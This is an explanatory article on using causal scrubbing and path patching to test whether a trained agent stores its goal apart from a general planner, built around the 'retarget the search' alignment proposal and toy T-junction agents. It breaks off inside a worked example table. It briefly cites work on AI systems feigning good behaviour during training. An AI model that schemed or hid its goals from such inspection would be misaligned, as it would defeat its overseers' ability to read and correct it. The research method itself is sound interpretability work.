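# Testing whether a trained agent keeps its goal separate from its search, with causal scrubbing and path patching

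## The claim under test and the idea of swapping activations

Causal scrubbing and path patching test explanations of how a trained neural network works. Both run the network on one input, replace some of its internal activations with those from another input, and measure how the output changes. If an explanation implies that a replacement is harmless but the output gets much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. These methods can test the claim that an agent, a network that chooses actions, stores its current goal in one place and works out how to reach it in another. The claim also holds that the second part would work just as well for a different goal. If this were true of a capable AI system, its developers could look up its goal and change it.

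### Networks, activations and a T-junction

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another list of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by coefficients called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums and passes the results on. A training procedure, usually a form of gradient descent, starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction slightly improves the output. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers passed between layers, vary with the input. For an agent, the input is what it observes and the output is a choice of action, and training typically makes choices that earn a reward more likely.

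The running example is an invented agent that was never trained and is far simpler than any real one. It stands at the foot of a T-shaped corridor with an apple at the end of one arm and a key at the end of the other. A sign shows which one to fetch. One activation, *g*, is +1 when the sign shows the apple and −1 when it shows the key. Another, *s*, is +1 when the apple is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The last part of the network computes a score, 3 × *g* × *s*, and the agent turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

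| Sign | Apple lies | Key lies | *g* | *s* | Score | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | left | right | +1 | +1 | +3 | 95% |
| apple | right | left | +1 | −1 | −3 | 5% |
| key | left | right | −1 | +1 | −3 | 5% |
| key | right | left | −1 | −1 | +3 | 95% |

The agent fetches the right object 95% of the time. Its goal representation is *g*, the activations claimed to hold only what the agent is currently pursuing. Its planner is the multiplication, the part claimed to turn a goal and a situation into an action. The planner is also goal-agnostic, since the same components do the same computation whichever goal they receive. All this is true here because the agent was built that way, but with a real network, researchers have only the weights and a guess about the structure.

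### Retargeting the search

Two posts by the alignment researcher John Wentworth did much to spread the guess. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022), he proposed that with good enough interpretability tools, one could align an AI system directly, by a strategy he named "Just Retarget the Search". The strategy rests on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds studying the same world converge on the same concepts. If it holds, the system will contain an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction). The second, from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is that training will produce a general-purpose internal search process that accepts different targets.

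Given both, the procedure is to find the internal concept that corresponds to the chosen target, find the search process, and rewire the search or set its input so that it works towards that concept. Wentworth's main argument for the strategy is that it removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system ends up pursuing something other than what its training was meant to instil. It leaves open which target to choose. He also acknowledged that developers would probably have to redo the retargeting throughout training, and that they might have to compose the target from the system's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He would not want to try the plan on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, still ends in retargeting the search, though a commenter doubted that anyone could point a search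 at a specification of human values even if the search accepted any target.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), published five days after the first post, defined "search" as a process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and uses any method to return a plan that scores well on it. Many readers had taken the word to mean only generating candidate plans and discarding the bad ones. A person planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, rarely compares whole trips. They look for a free slot in the calendar, because time is scarce, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be.

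Wentworth argues that training should produce a general search that can take different goals, because such a search is a compact solution. The fewer weights a solution needs, the more weights are free to take any value, so compact solutions fill more of the space that training explores and are easier to find. An agent that meets many kinds of problem can handle them more compactly with one general search than with a separate method for each. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same route-finder can find both if it accepts any pair of endpoints.

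### Do heuristics depend on the goal?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised the most useful objection in the comment thread under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A network limited to 10^15 arithmetic operations cannot examine 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the selection happens in whatever process proposes those plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may change little. Efficient search algorithms such as A*, a standard method for finding routes, rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which options deserve attention. Shah held that these heuristics are specific to the setting and the goal, and would have to be even more specific in a powerful system. Anyone who swapped the goal would then have to swap the heuristics too, and could not work out the new ones just from knowing the right goal.

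Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance to the target is a good guide to which way to explore, and it works equally well for every target. A person short of time does well to fix the time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. A general method for making heuristics, called relaxation, is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easy problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the hard one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance heuristic.

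Another commenter in the same thread raised a harder case, the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could be given a new objective, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But it judges positions by rules that estimate the chance of winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new objective.

Straight-line distance takes the target as an input, so a new target gives a new distance, whereas Stockfish's evaluation of a position takes no target because winning is built into its numbers. An experimenter can test a trained network's components one at a time to see which kind of heuristic it uses. This probably depends on training. A network trained only to win at chess gains nothing from keeping the target separate, but one trained to fetch whatever a sign showed could benefit from using the same components for different targets.

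Shah asked whether Wentworth had in mind a system that *is* a search for one fixed goal, or a system that calls a search routine on problems it generates. Wentworth answered that he meant roughly the second, and that only the outermost call would need a new target, since the search must still be able to generate its own subproblems. Shah granted that a trained network could have this structure, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

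### Networks without a goal slot

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, provides terms for this disagreement. It calls a system cleanly goal-directed if it has a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". A messily goal-directed system is a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, with no sharp line between its goals, its beliefs and its abilities. Carlsmith places humans somewhere in between, because they can reason their way through arbitrary new tasks but also act on impulse, such as reaching for a cookie without deciding to. Messier systems can be more efficient. For example, a bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, but loses that advantage if both switch to trading cryptocurrency.

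A network can lack the tidy structure in two ways. It may have a separate routine for each goal, with nothing shared between them. A T-junction agent of this sort would have one routine for going to the apple and another for going to the key, and the sign would switch one of them on. The switch would be something like a goal representation, but the agent would have no planner that could serve a third goal. Alternatively, the goal may be spread across the network as small biases in what it attends to, which options it considers and how it weighs them. Carlsmith noted that changing the goals of such a system might mean altering its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention together.

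*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is more sceptical that a trained agent keeps its goal separate from its search. It argues that an AI system learns heuristics triggered by particular contexts, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuit of a goal. It quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the drawbacks of full separation, which requires the network to keep information irrelevant to its present goal in case another goal needs it, and to forgo shortcuts that work for only one goal. This is the reverse of Wentworth's compactness argument, and neither side has measured whether the pressure for separation or the pressure against it is stronger.

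Their other argument would hold even if a network contained an explicit objective. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model drafts several operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. "Minimise lawsuits" would describe this system badly, because the drafts determine most of what it does. The point is close to Shah's. It also means that after finding a component that scores plans against a goal, one still has to find out how much of the behaviour that component controls.

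For language models, the most extreme rival view comes from *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), a post proposing that these models are vast collections of short, combinable computations. The evidence is mostly the author's impression that models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a new plan. Several commenters replied that short computations linked through a long chain of written reasoning can produce something quite unlike any one of them, as may happen in human thought.

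### What behaviour leaves open

Watching an agent's behaviour, however closely, cannot settle whether it keeps its goal separate from its search. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treated an agent's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function (what it is after) and a planner (how it turns that into action). They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

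Three of their constructions fit the T-junction agent. In the first, the agent has no goal, and its planner is a list of four stored responses, one for each row of the table. In the second, its only goal is to make exactly the turns it does make, and it picks the best turn at each moment. In the third, it has the opposite preferences and always picks the worst turn by those preferences. All three are extensionally equal to the original agent, meaning that they give the same output on every input considered, whatever their internal method.

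Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest account does not rule out such contrived constructions either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces a description, the contrived pairs are among the simplest available, and the pair that a sensible person would choose is more complex. More observation also doesn't help, because they already assumed that the observer knows the agent's behaviour perfectly. The simplicity argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, but the basic result does not depend on that argument.

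Behaviour still provides some evidence. If an agent fetches hundreds of objects that it never had to fetch in training, it is unlikely to be relying on a stored list of responses. It could still be using either one planner or a set of overlapping routines. Telling these apart requires looking inside the agent, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not do.

### Reading the goal and using it

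One way to look inside the agent is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or the agent from the activations. If a probe can predict from a certain layer whether the agent is after the apple or the key, that does not by itself show that the layer holds the goal.

The conclusion does not follow. The sign is part of the agent's input, so information about the goal enters the network at the first layer and may persist in many places where it does nothing. If the T-junction agent also had an activation *h* that copied the sign but that no later part of the network used, a probe on *h* would predict the goal perfectly, yet *h* would not affect any of the agent's turns. A probe would do as well on an agent that ignored the sign and always turned left. We can distinguish *h* from *g* only by changing *h* and measuring the output.

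Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a further difficulty for both behavioural measures and probes, which is how to distinguish pursuit of a goal from pursuit of a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. That seems too strong here, since whether an activation affects an action is a matter of fact. But a milder form of the difficulty remains. If the apple is the only red thing the agent ever sees, no experiment in that corridor will show whether *g* stands for "apple" or "red thing". Interventions can establish which activations affect the agent's actions, but the choice of label is still partly up to the experimenter.

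### Resampling

Both methods rely on resampling, which means replacing an activation with the value it takes on some other input. The input the network is processing is called the reference input, and the one that supplies the replacement is called the donor input.

Suppose the reference input is the first row of the table, where the goal is the apple and the apple is on the left. The donor is an input whose sign shows the key, so *g* is −1 when we run the network on it. We then run the network on the reference input, but replace *g* with −1 and compute everything after it as usual. The score becomes 3 × (−1) × (+1) = −3, and the chance of turning left drops from 95% to 5%. The agent now usually heads right, towards the key, although its sign still shows the apple. Making the same swap for *h* changes nothing. If we draw donors at random, half have the same goal as the reference input and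 leave the turn unchanged, while the other half reverse it, so the agent fetches the correct object half the time.

Simpler ways to knock out an activation are to set it to 0 (zero ablation) or to its average over many inputs (mean ablation). In the T-junction agent the average of *g* is also 0, so the two are equivalent. Either gives a score of 0 and an even chance of turning left, so the agent succeeds half the time, as it does under resampling. But after resampling the agent goes firmly for one of the two objects, sometimes the wrong one, whereas after ablation it has no goal. That state never arose in training, so nothing in training determined what the later layers should do with it, although they happen to do something sensible here.

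Zero and the mean need not be neutral values for *g*, the activation thought to carry the goal. Suppose training had settled on 0 for the key and 2 for the apple, and the planner had learned to use those values. Setting *g* to zero would then make the agent fetch the key, and the mean, 1, would be a value that no input ever produces. If the later layers happened to favor left turns when *g* was 1, mean ablation would look harmless in a test set where most correct turns were to the left and very harmful in one where most were to the right, even though *g* has the same role in both.

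A third problem is that a fixed value can hide a component's importance. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training so that the network does not come to depend on any single part. An agent trained this way might keep a second copy of the goal and use it whenever *g* is exactly 0. Zero ablation would make the agent switch to that copy and behave as before, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that *g* does not matter. Resampling puts a plausible but wrong goal in *g*, so the agent does not switch to the second copy and goes to the wrong object, which shows that *g* matters.

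Resampling avoids all three problems because each replacement is a value the network produced on a real input. Over many donor inputs, the activation keeps its usual spread of values but loses its connection to the current input. Cutting that connection lets us test whether the network uses what the activation carries.

Swapping activations between runs can create a combination the network has never met. In the corridor, every goal can occur with every layout, so any mixture of donor and reference input is familiar. In a richer world, such as the mazes and the survival game Craftax in which researchers have tested trained agents, a donor may supply a goal that makes no sense in the agent's current situation, such as opening a chest in a room without one. If the agent then behaves oddly, the cause may be the pairing rather than a mistake in the explanation, so the hypothesis has to include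 the choice of donors.

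## Writing the claim as a causal hypothesis

The claim that an agent keeps its goal separate from its planning is too vague to test by resampling. The experimenter first has to specify which activations should hold the goal, which components should do the planning, and which replacements should make no difference. Causal scrubbing and path patching therefore both start from a formal hypothesis, and what they can show depends heavily on how the experimenter writes it.

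### The three parts of a hypothesis

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at this AI safety organisation introduced the method, starts from a set of inputs and a quantity to explain. The quantity is usually the network's average loss, a number that rises as its outputs get worse. A hypothesis about how the network achieves that loss has three parts:

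- The network's graph, *G*, is a diagram of its computations. Each node is a computation, and each arrow carries the result of one computation to another. The experimenter may draw it in any way that is extensionally equal to the network on the chosen inputs.
- The interpretation graph, *I*, is a much smaller diagram whose nodes are variables that a person can understand.
- The correspondence, *c*, gives each node of *I* its own partner in *G*. The input goes with the input and the output with the output, and wherever *I* has an arrow between two nodes, *G* must have an arrow between their partners. Mathematicians call such a mapping an injective graph homomorphism.

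Under the hypothesis, any node of *G* without a partner is unimportant, so its activation could come from any input without harm. Similarly, if *I* has no arrow from one variable to another, nothing that passes directly from the first variable's partner to the second's should matter.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. In the interpretation graph, one node records whether the first number is above 3, another records whether the second is, and a third records whether either is. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) agree at the first node because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The hypothesis therefore implies that the activation at the network's matching node can be moved from one input to the other without affecting performance. The third number is not in the interpretation graph, so the experimenter may change it freely.

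The correspondence specifies where the network stores a variable, but not which activation stands for "above 3" and which for "not above 3". The test checks only whether inputs that agree on a variable are interchangeable at its node, so the result would be the same if the experimenter swapped the two labels.

A hypothesis is therefore informative only through what it leaves out of the network's computation. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023), comparing causal scrubbing with related methods, describe an interpretation graph that copies every node of the network and has each node store everything it receives. This hypothesis permits no replacements, so causal scrubbing accepts it for any network.

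Path patching uses a simpler format. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a hypothesis as a graph of the network, a list of the paths from input to output that matter, a measure of how far two outputs differ, and a distribution of pairs of reference and donor inputs. Such a hypothesis does not specify what any node represents. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer format, in which a group of activations can match one variable. It also makes each replacement in both the interpretation graph and the network, and compares their outputs. Testing a goal swap requires this comparison because the swap should change the action, and the interpretation graph has to predict the new action.

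### The graph for a goal and a planner

For an agent with a separate goal and planner, the interpretation graph has five nodes:

```
          ┌──> g (goal) ───────┐
input ────┤                    ├──> P(g, s) ──> action
          └──> s (situation) ──┘
```

The input contains both the instruction and the agent's view of its surroundings. The variable *g* depends only on the instruction, and *s* only on the surroundings. *P* takes *g* and *s* and returns a plan, which in the simplest case is a single move. If the experimenter is measuring loss, the graph also needs a final node that compares the action with the correct one.

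*P* does not have to be a good planner. Redwood Research points out that an interpretation graph can describe an imperfect rule, and the network should then fail wherever the rule does. If an agent always heads straight for its target and gets stuck behind walls, *P* should get stuck there too.

The graph has no direct arrow from the input to *P* or to the action. Geiger and colleagues relate this absence to an older idea in statistics, the complete mediator. Suppose we reduce a network to its input, one set of internal activations and its output. The activations are a complete mediator if they transmit the input's whole effect on the output, which happens exactly when the reduced graph needs no direct arrow from input to output. Here the goal representation should be a complete mediator only for the instruction, since information about the surroundings takes a separate route through *s*.

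### A T-junction agent with a bypass path

The apple-and-key agent fits this graph perfectly, so we cannot use it to show what happens when a hypothesis is partly wrong. From here on, we use a second invented agent at the same T-junction, now with doors instead of the apple and key. The agent receives the instruction "red" or "blue". The red door is on the left or the right, and the blue door is always on the other side. The four combinations of instruction and door position are equally likely.

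The activation *g* is +1 for "red" and −1 for "blue", and *s* is +1 when the red door is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. This agent also has an activation *b*, a second copy of the instruction. The agent's score for turning left is 2 × *g* × *s* + *b* × *s*.

| Instruction | Red door | *g* | *b* | *s* | Score through *g* | Score through *b* | Total score for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
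| red | left | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| red | right | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| blue | left | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| blue | right | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |

A score like this, before it is converted into a probability, is called a logit. The logit for the correct door is 3 in every row, so the agent chooses correctly 95% of the time, as the apple-and-key agent did. The route through *g* contributes 2 to this logit, and the route through *b* contributes 1. If the hypothesis names *g* as the goal representation, the route through *b* is a bypass path, which carries information about the goal to the output without passing through the goal representation. Without the bypass path, the logit would be 2 and the agent would choose correctly 88% of the time.

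### Four claims that can fail separately

The idea of a goal representation that feeds a general planner combines four claims:

- (a) The goal affects the action only through the goal representation.
- (b) The goal representation carries nothing but the goal.
- (c) The same planner components serve every goal.
- (d) Those components search for a plan instead of retrieving stored responses.

Claim (a) is false of the agent with the two doors because the agent has a bypass path, but claims (b) and (c) are true because *g* depends only on the instruction and the same arithmetic handles both colours.

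Claim (b) would fail if the experimenter picked an activation too late in the network. Suppose an agent combined the instruction and the layout early on and stored only the result, *t* = *g* × *s*, which is +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn. An experimenter might mistake *t* for the goal. Let the reference input have the instruction "red" and the red door on the left. If the donor has the same layout but the instruction "blue", patching in its *t* of −1 makes the agent turn right to the blue door, which looks like a successful goal swap. But if the donor has the instruction "blue" and the red door on the right, its *t* is +1 and the agent still goes left to the red door. A donor with the same goal and the opposite layout also exposes the mistake, because patching in its *t* sends the agent to the wrong door even though the replacement should change nothing.

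Claim (c) can fail while (a) and (b) both hold if the agent has a separate routine for each goal. Suppose one routine adds 3 × *s* to the score when *g* is +1, the other subtracts 3 × *s* when *g* is −1, and each otherwise does nothing. The total is always 3 × *g* × *s*, as in the apple-and-key agent. Goal swaps work perfectly because the new value of *g* switches on the other routine, but neither routine is used for both goals. An experimenter can detect this by resampling one component at a time, first on inputs with the instruction "red" and then on inputs with "blue". Each routine matters for only one colour, whereas a shared component would matter for both.

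A component could matter for every goal and still do a different job for each. A maze allows a stricter test. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component computes the distance to the target, whatever the target is. Its activation when a key is five steps away should then work equally well when a gem is five steps away. The experimenter can swap the activations between such runs and check that behaviour stays the same. This would also help settle, for that component, the dispute between Wentworth and Shah over whether heuristics depend on the goal. However, two separate routines might write their outputs to the same place in the same format. The swap would then succeed there even though the earlier computations differed, so the experimenter has to repeat it further upstream.

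The five-node graph does not express claim (d), because it treats the planner as a single node, and a search and a list of stored responses can produce the same *P*(*g*, *s*) for every goal and situation tested. To state the claim, the experimenter has to replace that node with the steps of the supposed search, such as listing the available moves, predicting the result of each, and comparing those results with the goal. The T-junction is too small for this, since it offers one choice between two doors, and a list of four answers covers every case.

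| Claim | How it could be false | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The goal acts only through its representation | A bypass path | Path patching along every route that avoids *g*; goal swaps; causal scrubbing |
| (b) The representation carries only the goal | It also holds the layout or the chosen move | Replacing *g* from donors with the same goal and a different situation, as causal scrubbing does; goal swaps between different situations |
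| (c) One planner serves every goal | A separate routine for each goal | Resampling planner components one at a time for each goal; exchanging intermediate results between goals |
| (d) The planner searches | Stored responses | Replacing intermediate steps of the supposed search; goals and situations absent from training |

Retargeting the search, in Wentworth's sense, would need all four. Goal swaps are the easiest of these tests to run and the most striking when they work, but they provide little evidence for (c) or (d), because an agent could pass every swap using a stored list of responses for each goal.

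### Redrawing the network's graph

An experimenter has to choose which parts of a network to treat as nodes in a causal graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator (2024)*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, criticizes researchers for often leaving these units undefined. The same computation can be drawn as many different graphs, and the choice of graph determines which hypotheses the experimenter can express.

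Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several useful ways to redraw a graph without changing its output. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, one can divide a layer into its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. One can also split a list of activations by position, so that a hypothesis can cover only some positions. Finally, one can write an activation as its average plus a deviation from that average. The average is the same for every input, so resampling changes only the deviation and tests whether it matters.

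For goals, the most important rewrite splits an activation into the part that lies in a subspace and the remainder. Suppose our agent had no neuron for *g* or *s*, but had two neurons with activations *u* = *g* + *s* and *v* = *g* − *s*. Neither neuron is a goal representation, because each mixes the instruction with the layout. But the pair (*u*, *v*) equals *g* × (1, 1) + *s* × (1, −1), so the goal lies along the direction (1, 1) and the layout along (1, −1).

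With the instruction "red" and the red door on the left, the neurons hold (2, 0). For a donor with the same layout and the instruction "blue", they hold (0, −2). Replacing only the part along (1, 1) with the donor's turns (2, 0) into (0, −2), the values the network would hold under the other instruction. Replacing *u* alone gives (0, 0), which no input produces. An experimenter who treated single neurons as the nodes would get a confusing result and might conclude that the agent had no separate goal.

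The right direction is rarely obvious in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. How it does this isn't apparent from its weights. But distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations, found directions that behave like the two intermediate answers, "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal".

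Another rewrite expresses claim (b) directly. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that judges whether the parentheses in a string balance. The team believed that one attention head encoded the proportion of opening parentheses. They wrote the head's output as a prediction from that proportion plus an error, and hypothesised that the error was unimportant. For a goal representation, the prediction could be the average activation for each goal across all situations. If the error can be taken from any other input without harming the agent's performance, the agent uses nothing in the activation beyond that average.

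The same study shows how a hypothesis's level of detail affects its score. The team first represented the transformer as just five computations, including three heads that pass information to the output. They then added claims about what those heads depend on, and measured performance on a scale where 100% is the intact network's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Performance was 88% with the claims about two of the heads and 84% with the claims about the third. It fell to 72% with all the claims together, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements. A high score for a graph with the whole planner in one node is therefore weak evidence of a goal-agnostic planner, and a somewhat lower score for a graph that shows the planner's parts could be stronger evidence.

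### Limits on redrawing

Some of the claims become meaningless if the network can be redrawn too freely. The expression 3 × *g* × *s* gives the same output as the pair of routines for "red" and "blue", so if any rewrite with the same output is allowed, an experimenter can split a shared planner into two separate ones, merge two into one, or even draw the network as one large table of inputs and outputs. In the comments under Jenner and colleagues' post, one reader argued that the usual way of drawing a network has no special status. Jenner replied that if all such rewrites were allowed, a hypothesis would no longer be a precise claim about the original computation.

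Jenner's point is decisive for claims (c) and (d), which concern how the network computes its answer as well as what the answer is. Anyone testing them should decide in advance what counts as a component, such as a neuron, a head or a direction within a layer. Splitting or grouping these units is reasonable, but inventing a separate copy of a unit for each goal assumes what the test is meant to establish.

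The hypothesis must also limit which functions can translate activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated. The main conditions are that the activations still distinguish between inputs and that the network can produce every output. One experiment matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Corresponding replacements in the network and the algorithm led to the same output 100% of the time, although the models could not do the task. As training went on, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match.

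With such a flexible function, the experimenter could find a "goal representation" in an agent that had learned nothing. Experimenters usually guard against this by allowing only linear directions, as in the example with *u* and *v*. But a linear search would miss a goal stored non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts that way. It seems sensible to choose the number of directions beforehand, fit them on one set of inputs and test them on another, and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the agent. If the copy scores just as well, the score is not evidence about what the agent learned.

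In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved that when a concept occupies a block of several activations, a reversible change of coordinates within each block preserves the causal meaning of the blocks, as long as the labels move along with any reordering. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one possible interpretation, though a particular interpretation may survive. Their main example has the same structure as an agent that stores the turn, *t*, and the layout, *s*, but not the goal, *g*, itself. The goal is still recoverable, because *g* = *t* × *s*, but setting it to "red" would require setting *t* equal to whatever *s* happens to be, so no fixed value of *t* means "red". Such an agent has all the information about its goal but no goal representation that an experimenter could replace on its own.

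Each test applies to one choice of graph, interpretation and correspondence. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that an experimenter who tests the wrong correspondence may miss real causal structure. A failure at one layer, or for one set of directions, rules out only that version of the claim.

### Agents with memory

The graphs so far run in one direction, from input to action. A recurrent agent also has a memory, a set of activations that it carries from one time step to the next, so its graph contains a loop. The standard way to remove the loop is to unroll the network by drawing a separate copy for each step. The memory at step 3 then depends on the observation at step 3 and the memory at step 2, and it determines the action at step 3. The copies share the same weights, but each has its own nodes.

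The interpretation graph needs a copy for each step as well, and the experimenter has to decide how the goal passes from one step to the next. If the agent sees the instruction only at the start, the graph needs an arrow from the goal at each step to the goal at the next. If the instruction is on a sign that stays in view, the agent may read it again at every step. Suppose the agent walks down a corridor for three steps before turning, and the experimenter replaces the goal representation only at step 2. An agent that reads the sign again at step 3 will restore the original goal and turn as before, so the goal representation will look unimportant. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to replace the representation at every step up to the turn.

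Actions also affect later observations. If a replacement makes the agent turn right instead of left, everything it sees afterwards will be different. One solution is to keep a recorded sequence of observations fixed and explain only the next action. Another is to add the environment's rules to the graph, which lets the test cover whole journeys but makes the graph much larger.

Some agents may also refine a plan over several internal passes before they act. Geiger and colleagues analyse a similar case, bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly passing through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. They draw one row of nodes for each pass. They can then keep only the list each pass produces, or merge all the passes into one set of nodes, which puts the loop back in the graph. For a planner, one row per pass is probably most useful, because the experimenter can then test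 whether the plan after one pass depends on the goal, the situation and the plan from the previous pass.

Unrolling takes a lot of computation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth in networks whose layers add to a running total, as most modern ones do, and every time step adds depth. Jenner and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing's running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph. For long tasks, experimenters will usually have to study a window of a few steps.

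### Choosing the inputs

The set of inputs is part of the hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that an explanation accurate on one dataset will generally not carry over to another. *Arithmetic in the Wild (2026)*, a study of the language model Llama, likewise defines a correct causal interpretation relative to a given set of input pairs. The claim "This agent has a goal-agnostic planner" should therefore be read as applying only to the goals and situations in that set.

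The best set combines every goal with every situation, so that every reference input has both kinds of donor available. Claim (b) needs donors with the same goal and a different situation, and a goal swap needs donors with a different goal. Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing can run only the tests that its data allow. If a hypothesis concerns texts with a certain first name at three exact positions and a certain surname at three others, there may be only one such text on the web, and nothing to swap it with. This is less of a problem for an agent in a simulated world, because the experimenter can usually generate any missing combination.

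A balanced grid also helps separate the goal from general habits. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking a language model which of two animals is bigger. The model may favour one answer only because the word is common. If the data also include the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger", that preference helps as often as it hurts, so it cancels out in the average. Similarly, a general tendency to turn left helps our agent on two of its four inputs and hurts it on the other two.

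The experimenter should hold out some of the goal-maze pairs. With 5 goals and 40 mazes there are 200 pairs, and the experimenter could set aside 40 so that each maze loses one goal and each goal loses eight mazes. Every goal and every maze would still appear in the remaining 160. If the experimenter finds the goal's direction using those 160, they can use the other 40 to test whether it holds for new combinations. An experimenter who controls the agent's training can learn more by keeping the 40 pairs out of that too. An agent that stores a response for each pair would have none for these, while one that combines a goal with a situation should still perform well.

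The experimenter should exclude impossible pairs, such as the goal of opening a chest in a room without one, both from the inputs and from the combinations that a replacement could create. But if that goal occurs only in rooms with chests, the goal and the room are no longer independent, because knowing the goal reveals something about the room. It is safer to choose a smaller set of situations in which every goal under test is possible.

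### When the claim cannot be tested

Suppose the red door is on the left in every input, so the instruction "red" always goes with a left turn and "blue" with a right turn. An activation that represents "go to the red door" would then have the same values as one that represents "turn left". Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot tell such features apart, because both divide the inputs into the same groups and so permit the same replacements. Path patching and goal swaps cannot separate them on these inputs either, so the activation could represent a goal or a finished decision that needs no further planning.

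A strong correlation causes nearly as much trouble as a perfect one. For example, an experimenter may study the agent that stores only the turn, *t*, and believe that *t* is the goal. The test exposes this error when a donor with the same goal has the opposite layout. If the red door is on the left in half the inputs, half of the donors with the same goal have the opposite layout. If it is on the left in 90% of them, two randomly chosen inputs have opposite layouts only 18% of the time, so the false hypothesis looks much better even though the agent is the same.

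When the correlation is only in the test data, the experimenter can remove it by adding the missing combinations. If it was also in the training data, adding them may still show whether the agent follows the colour or the side. But these combinations are new to the agent, so its behaviour on them may reveal little about how it handled the old inputs.

An agent trained on a single goal presents a more basic problem, because claims (a), (b) and (c) compare what happens under different goals. If our agent had only ever received the instruction "red", its goal representation would have the same value on every input, so replacing it with a donor's value would change nothing. The same would be true of any constant activation, so any of them would pass as the goal representation. The goal might not even be in the activations. Training could have built it into the weights, as the chance of winning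 is built into Stockfish's evaluation of a position. An experimenter could train the agent on more goals and then run the tests, but the results would describe the retrained network, which might have acquired a separate goal representation only because of the extra training.

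## Running causal scrubbing on the goal and the planner

Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that a hypothesis permits in a single run of the network, then measures how well the network still performs. Making the replacements together catches errors that single replacements miss. Suppose an agent stores its instruction in three places and follows the majority. An experimenter who resamples one copy at a time sees no change in behaviour and may conclude that none of the copies matters. But resampling all three from a run with the other instruction sends the agent to the wrong door. Jenner and colleagues give a similar majority-vote example, in which a false hypothesis passes every test that replaces only one node.

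### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the network's output and works back towards the input:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. This input determines the correct answer for the run.
2. Go to the output node and list the activations that feed into it.
3. For each of these activations that has a partner in the interpretation graph, draw a donor at random from all the inputs that give the partner the same value as the current input does. At the start, the current input is the reference input.
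4. For all the other activations on the list, draw one donor at random from the whole dataset, run the network on it, and use the activations it produces.
5. For each activation from step 3, move to its node, treat its donor as the current input, and repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop on reaching the network's input.
6. Compute the output from the activations collected in this way, and record the loss.
7. Repeat the whole process for many reference inputs and average the losses.

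Suppose the reference input for the two-door agent has the instruction "red" and the red door on the left, so the correct turn is left. The hypothesis names *g* as the goal representation and *s* as the situation, and leaves out *b*, the second copy of the instruction. One run might go like this:

| Activation | What the donor has to share | Donor drawn | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
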